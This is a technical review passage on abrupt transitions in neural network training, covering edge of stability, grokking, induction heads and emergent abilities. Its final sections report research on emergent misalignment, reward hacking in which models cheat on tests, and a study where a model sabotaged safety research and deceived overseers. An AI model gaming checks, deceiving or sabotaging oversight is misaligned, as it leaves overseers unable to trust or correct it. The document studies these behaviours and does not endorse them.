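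Training can end just below the stability limit. One example is a network with two weights, x and y, output xy, and loss ((xy)² − 1)²/4. Its minima form a curve, and they are sharper where one weight is much larger than the other. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) derives a final sharpness of about 2/η − η/2, where η is the learning rate, if training starts with sharpness slightly above the limit of 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, the final sharpness is about 19.95 and the limit is 20.

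Gan reports that the coefficient appears to be positive in practical networks, but nobody has explained why.

### Does gradient descent have to reach the limit?

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stays near the limit once it is there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why it gets there in the first place. If a step has length d and the curvature along it is r, suitably averaged over the step, the loss changes by

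−d² (2 − ηr) / (2η)

The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if it is above. Adding up all the steps gives

average curvature = 2/η − 2 (starting loss − final loss) / E

where E is the sum of the squared step lengths, and longer steps count for more in the average. If training keeps taking steps of substantial length, E grows without limit. The loss can fall only so far, so the average curvature has to approach 2/η. In 4,000-step runs at four learning rates, Litman found that it did.

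However, the formula doesn't guarantee that the steps stay large. On a parabola with curvature 1, starting at x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the steps shrink so quickly that E never exceeds 0.053. The formula then correctly gives an average curvature of 1, far below the limit of 20. It shows that prolonged movement requires curvature near the limit, but it doesn't explain why a network's sharpness rises enough to allow it.

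Litman also measured how the alternation begins in a two-layer linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by weights. The alternation's size grew with the square root of the distance past the critical learning rate. Litman proved that the alternation in such networks always starts continuously from zero, however many units the middle layer has. This is good evidence of a soft flip bifurcation in a simple network, but it doesn't establish whether the bifurcation is soft in nonlinear ones. Litman's and Gan's bifurcation results also require a smooth loss, which excludes many networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a kink.

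### Why does the sharpness rise?

Damian and colleagues assume progressive sharpening, and Gan lists its cause as an open problem. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers have proved that sharpening occurs in deep linear networks but still lack a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that it also occurs in a very small nonlinear network. With suitable starting weights, some examples move closer to the boundary between the two classes, where the loss curves more strongly, and the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η.

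The rise in sharpness seems to come more from the network and its data than from the optimizer. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same image classifier with ten optimizers over a huge range of learning rates. After they corrected for each optimizer's overall step size, the sharpness followed almost the same curve in every case until it neared the stability limit. The optimizer mainly determined where that limit was. Sharpness doesn't always rise, since at low learning rates it fell during the 200,000 steps of training.

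There are several partial explanations. In a solvable model from *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), the main cause is uneven noise in the training labels, but the model doesn't produce an edge of stability. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) connects sharpening with changes in how the network represents its input.

### Itin's test of delayed instability

During training, the sharpness usually rises gradually while the learning rate stays fixed, so the system crosses its stability limit slowly. By the entry-exit rule, the instability should then appear some time after the crossing, at a point that depends on the sharpness at the start.

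Itin tested this in a small network trained on 2,000 pictures of clothing, using full batches and a momentum of 0.9. R is the sharpness divided by its limit, so its critical value is 1. After training the network for 1,500 steps at R = 0.5, Itin raised R at a nearly constant rate by adjusting the learning rate at every step. A second copy of the network took the same steps but started 0.000001 away along the sharpest direction. The distance between the copies in that direction showed how a small disturbance shrank and then grew back.

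Itin ran 81 such ramps. The disturbance shrank by up to eight orders of magnitude, and in every run it returned to its starting size at exactly the step that a linear model with no fitted constants predicted. When R rose by 0.003 per step from 0.1, the disturbance recovered at R = 1.115. The entry-exit rule, which is exact only for infinitely slow sweeps, predicts 1.118. When R started at 0.9, the disturbance recovered at 1.020, compared with a prediction of 1.029.

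The delay is short compared with the distance swept because disturbances grow much faster above the limit than they decay below it, where they shrink by about 5 percent per step. A disturbance grows by about 16 percent per step at R = 1.01 and by 77 percent at R = 1.1.

Enough random noise in the gradients removed the effect of the starting point. With noise of 10⁻⁹ per weight, the recovery point still depended on where the sweep began. At 10⁻⁷, it was between 1.05 and 1.06 for every start up to R = 0.5. At 10⁻⁵, the instability appeared as soon as R passed the limit.

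This is strong evidence for delayed loss of stability in a real network, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Itin controlled the sweep and began near a well-trained state, where the sharpest direction behaved almost linearly. In ordinary full-batch training of ResNet-32, a larger image network, the sharpness rose on its own. The faster it rose, the further it overshot the limit, as the theory predicts (correlation 0.82 over 15 runs). But the overshoot was larger than the simplified model predicted, and Itin could not identify what determined its size.

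### How does this compare with flutter?

Den Hartog's clamping test suggests that the alternation is self-excited, because the full-batch gradient stops changing direction when the weights are held still. But the instability differs from wing flutter in several ways.

| | Flutter of a wing | Gradient descent past its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | Wind speed | Learning rate times sharpness |
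| Critical eigenvalue | A complex pair reaches the imaginary axis | A real eigenvalue reaches −1 |
| Period | Depends on the wing and the air | Two steps |
| Directions of motion needed | Two, bending and twisting | One |
| Cause of growth | The air does net work on the wing | Each step overshoots the minimum |
| Limit on growth | Forces that change at large amplitude | Changing curvature and movement toward lower sharpness |
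| Onset | Soft or hard | Soft or hard |

The oscillation's two-step period comes from the algorithm, and the instability disappears if the steps are small enough, whereas flutter occurs in continuous time. Gradient descent is more like a galloping power line, because both need only one direction of motion to become unstable.

The most important difference is that the oscillation in training changes its own control parameter. As the weights oscillate, they move toward lower sharpness, whereas a wing's flutter doesn't slow the wind. A closer comparison is an iced power line that shakes off some of its ice whenever it gallops, while freezing rain keeps adding more. Such a line could stay near its critical value for a long time.

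### Does the model itself change?

Crossing the limit changes how the weights move during training but doesn't by itself change what the model does. The alternation ends when training stops, and Itin distinguishes these bifurcations of the optimizer from bifurcations in the trained network's behavior. A spike in the loss isn't sufficient evidence of a bifurcation. Farid uses the term only when someone can show that a parameter has crossed a stability threshold.

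Crossing the limit can affect the finished model by changing which of many possible solutions training finds. In Hofmann's solvable models, a learning rate past the limit moves the weights toward flatter minima, where the layers contribute more evenly.

Sharpness may also matter later. Engineers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which raises the limit and lets the sharpness grow. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked a measure of sharpness in a language model over 4 trillion tokens of training text. The measure dropped early, then rose through the rest of training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found a similar rise in five language models. As a proxy for sharpness, it used how much the models' predictions changed after random changes to their weights. It also found that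 a model's sharpness before fine-tuning affects how far its internal features drift during fine-tuning.

These influences on the result of training are gradual, and none of them shows that a model gains an ability or changes its behavior when it reaches the edge of stability. Itin also looked for a link with grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after memorizing its training examples, and found none.

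## Are sudden gains in ability bifurcations?

An AI model can gain an ability suddenly in more than one sense. Its test score may rise steeply within a short stretch of training. A large model may pass a test that smaller models trained the same way all fail. A model with fixed weights may switch its behavior when someone varies an outside parameter, such as the strength of an input. Only the last case resembles a wind-tunnel experiment, where an engineer can hold the wind speed constant and check whether the resting state is stable. Training time can't stay constant while training continues, and changing the model's size means training a new network.

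### A steep rise without a threshold

One of the simplest possible networks has two layers with a single weight in each, u and v, and multiplies its input by uv. If the correct multiplier is 1, the loss is (1 − uv)²/2. When the two weights start out equal and the training steps are very small, the product a = uv obeys

a′ = 2a(1 − a)

Suppose a starts at 10⁻⁶. By time 5 it has grown more than 20,000-fold but is still only 0.02, and the loss has fallen by just 4 percent. Near time 6.9, a reaches half its final value, and it climbs from 10 to 90 percent of that value in 2.2 units of time. Someone watching the loss would see a long plateau and then a sudden drop.

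No bifurcation occurs, because the equation stays the same throughout. From the start, a = 0 is unstable and a = 1 is stable. Starting from a = 10⁻¹² instead doubles the wait to 13.8 but leaves the length of the rise at 2.2. The plateau resembles delayed loss of stability, except that here the initial state was never stable.

The weights in this example start near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Gradient descent is slow there because the slope is almost zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on how AI models work internally, describes how training can pass several saddles one after another, with a rapid drop in loss after each.

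### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that harsh scoring creates many of these jumps. For example, if a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, then raising the accuracy per token from 50 to 80 to 95 percent raises the score from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

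The choice of score doesn't explain every sudden gain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful networks rose gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one based on the loss.

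They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion weights. They randomized part of it and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent all scored about as well as random guessing or better. Copies of a model three times as large did not split at 10 percent.

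In the addition task, one change was abrupt even across the whole population. The successful group first appeared when the networks had three layers or, in another series, two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use.) A new outcome became possible there, much as a saddle-node bifurcation creates a new resting state. But layers and heads come in whole numbers, so one can't follow a growth rate continuously through zero. The successful group also became a majority only well above this threshold.

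Finding that results fall into two groups doesn't prove that training has two stable end states. In the two-weight network, suppose the starting values of *a* are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, and every run stops at time 6.9. About two-thirds of the runs end either below 10 percent or above 90 percent, although all would reach 100 percent if they continued.

A fixed stopping time can also create an apparent threshold in network size if larger networks learn faster. Suppose every run starts at 10⁻⁶ and stops at time 6. As the coefficient in the equation increases from 1.5 to 2, 2.5 and 3, the final value rises from 1 percent to 14, 77 and 98 percent.

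There is evidence that something like this happens in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines saved copies of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All twenty models with 160 or 410 million weights learned to do this, but some smaller ones had not by the end of training, at 143,000 steps. The ability appeared at a different time for each seed, and on average earlier in larger models.

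The bottleneck was learning where to direct attention. When the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model that could do a task and inserted them into the previous copy, that copy gained most of the improvement. For most of training, the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart, so a rise in ability that took several hundred steps would look like a single jump.

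### How induction heads form

Many language models can repeat a pattern they have seen only once. For example, if an unfamiliar full name appears early in a text, a model can supply the surname when the first name appears again. This depends on an induction head, a circuit of two attention heads in successive layers. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. The second uses this information to find the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads as forming in a sharp phase transition that coincides with a bump in the training loss.

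Two later analyses explain the abruptness without a loss of stability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a simplified transformer from zero weights changes only 19 independent quantities. In the paper's experiments, only three of these formed the induction head, and fixing the other 16 at zero made it form slightly faster. In the continuous limit of gradient descent, the three always emerge in the same order, and the total time they take grows with the square of the input length.

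Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol depended on the one before. The networks first learned to predict from the overall frequencies of the symbols, plateaued for a long time, and then improved abruptly as an induction head formed. A rough calculation puts the plateau at a saddle, but a more careful one shows that weak regularities in the data tilt the loss slightly toward the induction head, so the plateau is not an exact equilibrium. The induction head's two attention patterns strengthen steadily from the beginning, and the loss falls steeply once they are strong enough.

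Gibson and colleagues tested predictions of this account. When they removed one of the regularities, the corresponding attention pattern grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to time, as predicted. For networks trained only on the last symbol of each sequence, the theory also predicts that lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols should multiply the waiting time by about 3.3, whereas the square law that Muşat and colleagues derived for a different task would multiply it by 16. The measured waiting times matched the theory's prediction under simple gradient descent, but the theory did not cover more sophisticated optimizers.

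Gibson and colleagues also found a threshold in the training data, whose sequences came from a fixed set of randomly chosen rules. Networks memorized the rules when there were fewer than about 94 and formed an induction head when there were more. Of 64 networks trained with 94 rules, some formed an induction head early and the others didn't form one within 50,000 steps. Slowing down the induction head's formation roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the network memorize raised it tenfold. The threshold therefore marks a change in which circuit forms faster, and such a change doesn't require an equilibrium to lose stability.

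Large models don't always show a sharp transition. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) distinguishes the formation of induction heads in models with about a billion weights from a much later change in which many heads attend to the first token. This change was sharp in one model and gradual in others, depending on the training data and the architecture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites controlled experiments in which individual heads developed gradually and only their combined effect rose sharply.

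### Grokking as a phase transition

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers, where a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 53, for example, 40 plus 20 gives 7.

Many researchers call grokking a phase transition. A steep learning curve is weak evidence for this, because the two-weight network has one too. A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size, so a proper test has to compare systems of different sizes.

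Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, treated p as the system size and varied the fraction of all possible sums in the training set as the control parameter. They measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, which tends to accompany generalization. As p increased, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper. At a training fraction of about 0.4, a statistic that compares the spread of results across 50 seeds had the same value for different p, as expected if they share a boundary. Near the boundary, the variation among seeds kept growing with p, whereas it would level off if the change were smooth.

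This is better evidence for a phase transition than a single steep curve, but it rules out only one simple model of smooth change. It also concerns the state of the network late in a run of up to 40,000 steps, and does not explain why generalization comes so long after memorization.

The kind of transition is still uncertain. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) proposed a first-order transition, in which two states can coexist at the boundary, as ice and water do at the freezing point. Bi and colleagues found one sign of this at their two largest values of p, but the results did not split into two groups across seeds.

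### Escape from a trap or a saddle

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) bases its account on an actual bifurcation. The paper analyzes linear networks with three layers and a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is strong, the network can't represent a weak feature of the data. As the penalty falls through a critical value, a saddle-node bifurcation creates a new stable state that includes the feature. The old state remains stable too, so a network already in it stays there until the noise from random batches carries it out.

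The account predicts that waiting times follow the Arrhenius law, which also describes escape from repetition loops in text. The logarithm of the waiting time should increase linearly with the ratio of batch size to learning rate. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate tenfold, a straight line explained 99 percent of the variation. Trapped networks took about 5,500 passes through the data to learn the feature.

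However, networks that started from random weights took only about ten passes. Ersoy and Wiesner had to create the trap by first training with a stronger penalty, whereas ordinary grokking starts from random weights. Linear networks also can't memorize arbitrary examples. With only 25 training examples, the experiment did reproduce a delayed fall in test error, but that network also started in the trap.

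Escape from a saddle does not by itself explain grokking. If it did, networks should grok sooner where the loss curves downward more steeply, but *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports the opposite. Networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, grokked with a steepest downward curvature of only about −15 to −17, while networks trained without it never grokked, even at about −50.

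Other measurements also point to weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks grokked when the overall size of their weights fell to a particular level. At one strength of weight decay, this level stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time before grokking changed sevenfold. The level rose to 55 and then 63 with weaker weight decay, so it isn't a universal critical value.

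*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes 1,890 transformers trained with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Among those that grokked, the product of the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps needed to reach 80 percent test accuracy had a median of 0.92. Over that many steps, weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 40 percent of their original size. The boundary between networks that grokked and those that only memorized followed a curve along which the learning rate was inversely proportional to the weight decay. A boundary of this shape could arise simply because every network needs a similar total amount of weight decay to grok, and training ended before some had received it.

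Near such boundaries, very small disturbances can decide the outcome. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a network with 12,000 weights. Changing the number of processor threads, or moving from a CPU to a GPU, alters only the rounding errors. For a sixth of the random seeds, this changed whether the network grokked, but the overall success rate did not noticeably change. A dramatic effect in one run is therefore poor evidence for any of these accounts.

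### Does training prefer the simpler solution?

Singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe, compares solutions by how many nearby weight settings work almost as well. Near a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is smaller for simpler solutions. With n training examples, the theory favors the solution with the lowest value of

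n × loss + λ log n

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ is preferred. A more complex solution with a lower loss becomes preferred once the number of training examples, n, is large enough. For example, if its loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 10, it is preferred above about 9,100 examples. The preferred solution can therefore change abruptly as the training set grows.

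But grokking happens while the training set stays the same. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore use the theory to rank the memorizing and generalizing solutions, and leave the time of the switch to the details of training. They trained small networks on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Although they estimated λ only from the training examples, it rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy increased. The fall is consistent with a move to a simpler solution. However, an ordinary measure of average curvature followed almost the same course until the end of the transition, so the result is not strong evidence for this theory in particular.

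In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict the timing as well. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in the quantity above from before grokking to after. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. The slope had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. In a test on another kind of small network, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. In the Arrhenius law, the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which can be large even if the states differ little. Lakkapragada lists measuring that barrier as future work.

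### Do loss spikes cause grokking?

With adaptive optimizers, grokking often coincides with spikes in the training loss, so instability at the edge of stability could push a network toward the general rule. If so, damping the spikes should delay grokking. Itin tested this on modular addition with two methods that limit the size of large steps. The methods reduced the median height of the largest spike after memorization about fourfold, with no significant delay in grokking. Runs with larger spikes did not grok earlier, and large spikes in runs without weight decay did not lead to grokking. Itin used only three seeds per method, so the test could have missed a small effect, but the result is evidence against spikes as the main cause of grokking.

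### Memories that form by bifurcation

Abilities arise through bifurcations most clearly in a Hopfield network, a model of memory in which every artificial neuron is connected to every other. Each memory is a stable resting state, and the network recalls it by starting from a distorted version of the pattern and changing until it reaches that state.

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, trained a network of 81 neurons on six random patterns, showing each for 12 units of time and repeating the series. During training, the connection between two neurons moved toward a positive value when both were active in the same direction and toward a negative value when they were active in opposite directions. To look for bifurcations, the researchers fixed the weights at their values from a given time in training, switched off the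 input, and found all the resting states they could, along with their eigenvalues. Training time is a proper control parameter here because it stays constant while the network's state changes during recall.

At first, the only resting state had every neuron at zero. It lost stability at time 6.5 in a pitchfork bifurcation, which created two stable states. Saddle-node bifurcations added two more at time 22.88 and another four at about 35.9.

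A short calculation gives nearly the same time for the pitchfork. While the network is learning its first pattern, all connections have about the same strength, w, apart from their signs. With the network's settings, a small disturbance in the shape of the pattern then grows at the rate

−1 + 47w

This passes zero at w = 0.021. The connections strengthen by about 1/300 per unit of time, so they reach this strength after about 6.6 units.

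Bifurcations also destroyed memories. By time 500 the network had a separate memory of the fifth pattern, but by time 2,000 it had lost it, although the same six patterns were still repeating. Essex and colleagues found that bifurcations of the same kind cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned when it switches to a new task. At the end of training, the network had separate memories of four patterns and a single blended memory of the other two. With six different random patterns, it formed a separate memory of each.

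None of these changes is a Hopf bifurcation. The connection between any two neurons is equally strong in both directions, so all the eigenvalues are real, as in continuous gradient descent, and recall can't oscillate.

*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) used a similar method on networks trained to generate images. At several stages of training, the researchers fixed the weights, raised and lowered an external field that favored some images over others, and traced hysteresis loops. They repeated the sweep at several speeds, which helps distinguish true hysteresis from a delay.

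Both kinds of network are much simpler than a language model, and they run until they settle. Farid points out that a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100, so the idea of a stable resting state applies only approximately to a single pass. But one can still freeze its weights and vary a single parameter in the same way.

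## Do abrupt changes in a model's conduct show a threshold, a jump and hysteresis?

A language model's conduct can change abruptly while its skills stay much the same. For example, it may start to give malicious advice or cheat on tests it could have passed honestly. Researchers often call such shifts phase transitions. To compare them with flutter or hunting, we need to know what the control parameter is, whether the change is sharp under a continuous measure, whether it reverses at the same parameter value, and whether the new conduct strengthens itself, as a growing vibration does.

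### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on a set of 48. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misconduct largely disappeared.

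*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes two later studies that looked for the moment of change. Edward Turner and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, and found that the adapters learned misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch used order parameters, a term from physics for quantities whose values distinguish one phase from another. They found that the size of the gradient peaked well before behavior changed, so the peak could serve as an early warning.

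Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce the transition. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice and compared the adapter's direction of movement before and after each step. The model became misaligned. The adapter changed direction sharply near step 200 of the first training phase, but this didn't coincide with a change in the misalignment rate, and it didn't happen again in later phases.

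As with the two-weight network, a steep rise during training doesn't require a threshold. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that the effect of a training step on the probability of misaligned answers, p, contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1. If bad data raise the log-odds of a misaligned answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.01 per step from −7, p stays below 1 percent for 240 steps, then reaches 10 percent at step 480 and 50 percent at step 700.

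### Varying the dose of bad data

The share of bad examples in the training data is a better control parameter than training time, because researchers can hold it constant. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied this share. Mild misalignment appeared at 75 percent with flawed code and at 25 percent with subtly wrong health advice. A "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies speech by morally dubious characters, was already more active at 5 percent, when the misalignment score was still zero. Part of the apparent threshold may therefore come from a score that can't detect small changes.

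Whether a threshold appears can also depend on the prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed flawed code with harmless conversations. On the eight questions from the original study, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4 percent even when flawed code made up 90 percent of the data. Betley and colleagues had found a misalignment rate of 20 percent with flawed code alone, so this looks like a threshold somewhere above 90 percent flawed code. But when the prompt also asked for answers in the form of computer code, the rate was already 22.3 percent with 20 percent flawed code, and rose only to 25.0 percent with 90 percent flawed code.

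Those figures are averages over several questions. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly beyond a certain dose, while on others it peaked at an intermediate dose and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies at some of the doses and concluded that chance could not explain the decline.

The share of bad data doesn't fully determine the outcome either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20 percent of the bad examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Training length also matters. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that blocking certain internal features suppressed misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training. An experiment that always stops after one pass could therefore overestimate the critical dose.

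### What a continuous measure shows

In many of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate depends on both cutoffs. Such cutoffs can create apparent jumps in conduct, just as pass-or-fail scoring can create apparent jumps in ability. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores, so the rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

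A misalignment rate of a few percent is also weak evidence that a model has passed a threshold set by malicious data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that, under similar cutoffs, 5.9 and 4.5 percent of coherent answers counted as misaligned in models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences.

Nadaf avoided cutoffs by comparing the log-probabilities that a model assigned to fixed misaligned and aligned answers. The first step of training on flawed code shifted this measure toward misaligned answers. The shift at that step also predicted which prompts would shift most later, and the relation was as strong at step 20 as at step 375. These results show no sign of a late jump. However, at most 5.2 percent of the answers that the models trained on flawed code wrote themselves counted as misaligned, so the experiment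 may have ended too early to show a larger shift.

In another experiment, Nadaf added a pattern of "reckless persona" activity to the original model while it answered, without changing its weights. As Nadaf strengthened the pattern, the misalignment rate rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. The pattern's strength is a proper control parameter, and the misalignment rate rose steeply with it but passed through intermediate values.

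This experiment can't produce hysteresis, however. The weights are fixed and each answer starts from a fresh prompt, so the answers can't depend on whether the strength was previously higher or lower. Hysteresis in conduct requires memory, either in weights that are still changing or in text the model reads.

### When training rewards cheating

In reward hacking, a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. Performance on the true goal fell in five cases, and in four of them conduct changed abruptly as the networks grew larger. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars, but the true goal was a short commute.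 Small networks let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left those passengers stuck.

The true reward is a continuous measure, so its sharp drop is better evidence of an abrupt change than a sharp drop in a pass-or-fail score would be. But the main control parameter was network size, and nobody can test for hysteresis by gradually shrinking a trained agent to see whether it starts letting cars merge again. The jump also doesn't require feedback, because the best available strategy changes all at once when a network becomes large enough for blocking the ramp to earn slightly more than merging.

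In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of cheating by a language model. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the researchers gave a model information about how to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments used in developing Claude. All their measures of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. CyberScoop reports that the model sabotaged safety research and framed colleagues, although the researchers had not trained it to do either.

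Cheating doesn't always spread this way. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but showed no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic substantially reduced the spread by presenting cheating as acceptable in the training prompts, so the link between cheating and other misconduct may depend on how training presents cheating. The other misconduct may therefore have risen suddenly because cheating did, rather than because it had its own threshold.

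### Why cheating takes off

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more often. The simplest equation for this process is

p′ = k p(1 − p)

where p is now the share of attempts that cheat and k is proportional to the extra reward that cheating earns over honest work. If k is negative, cheating dies out. If k is positive, even rare cheating spreads until it dominates. The critical value is k = 0, where a real eigenvalue changes sign, so this is not a Hopf bifurcation and no oscillation follows.

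Cheating becomes common only some time after k turns positive. If a model cheats on 1 percent of attempts at first and k is 0.05 per step, it cheats on half of them after 92 steps. If it cheats on only 0.1 percent at first but k is 0.1, it reaches half sooner, after 69 steps.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, also found that a higher initial rate of cheating did not necessarily bring an earlier onset. They studied 325 training runs with small Qwen models on coding problems and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheated. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing, which also varied between runs with identical settings. Using a simulator, they found an order of problems that let training continue almost twice as long before onset.

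An onset defined this way marks when cheating becomes common, not when the cheat-free state loses stability. Other definitions also depend on the choice of cutoffs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies 12 pairs of cutoffs and takes the step they select most often.

A better test varies the reward for honest work. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that first cheated, then mostly solved problems honestly, and then returned to cheating. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. When they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models they tested returned to cheating sooner. On easier problems, which gave more chances to earn an honest reward, one of the two never returned to cheating. These results fit the equation, because scarce honest rewards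 raise k. However, a single return to cheating is not a sustained oscillation, and showing hysteresis would require restoring the honest reward afterward.

### Does cheating make further cheating more rewarding?

In the equation above, common cheating gets more reinforcement than rare cheating, but only one outcome is stable at any value of k other than zero. Two stable outcomes require stronger feedback, in which cheating becomes more profitable as it spreads. Suppose the advantage is k + p/2 instead of k:

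p′ = (k + p/2) p(1 − p)

Rare cheating still grows only when k is above zero, but once cheating is universal, it persists until k falls below −0.5. At k = −0.2, a model that cheats on 30 percent of attempts returns to honesty, while one that cheats on 50 percent ends up cheating on every attempt. The threshold is 40 percent, and it corresponds to the unstable limit cycle in a hard onset.

This could happen in training if cheating displaced practice at honest solutions, so that honest attempts earned less. The evidence for this is weak. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward leveled off in two models when cheating began and dropped in two others. The drop could mean that those two models were getting worse at solving problems honestly, but it would also occur if cheats simply replaced some correct answers.

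Feedback through text is easier to demonstrate. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of ten word games, with a record of earlier games in their input. They could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Models often needed several games to discover this, but after cheating once they almost always did it again. Some of this repetition may reflect knowledge of the exploit more than a growing tendency to cheat.

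Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated if the shared record of teammates' work was empty, and 94 percent cheated if they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. What agents had seen earlier clearly affected their later conduct, but this doesn't show that the difference would last, as it would if both kinds of conduct were stable.

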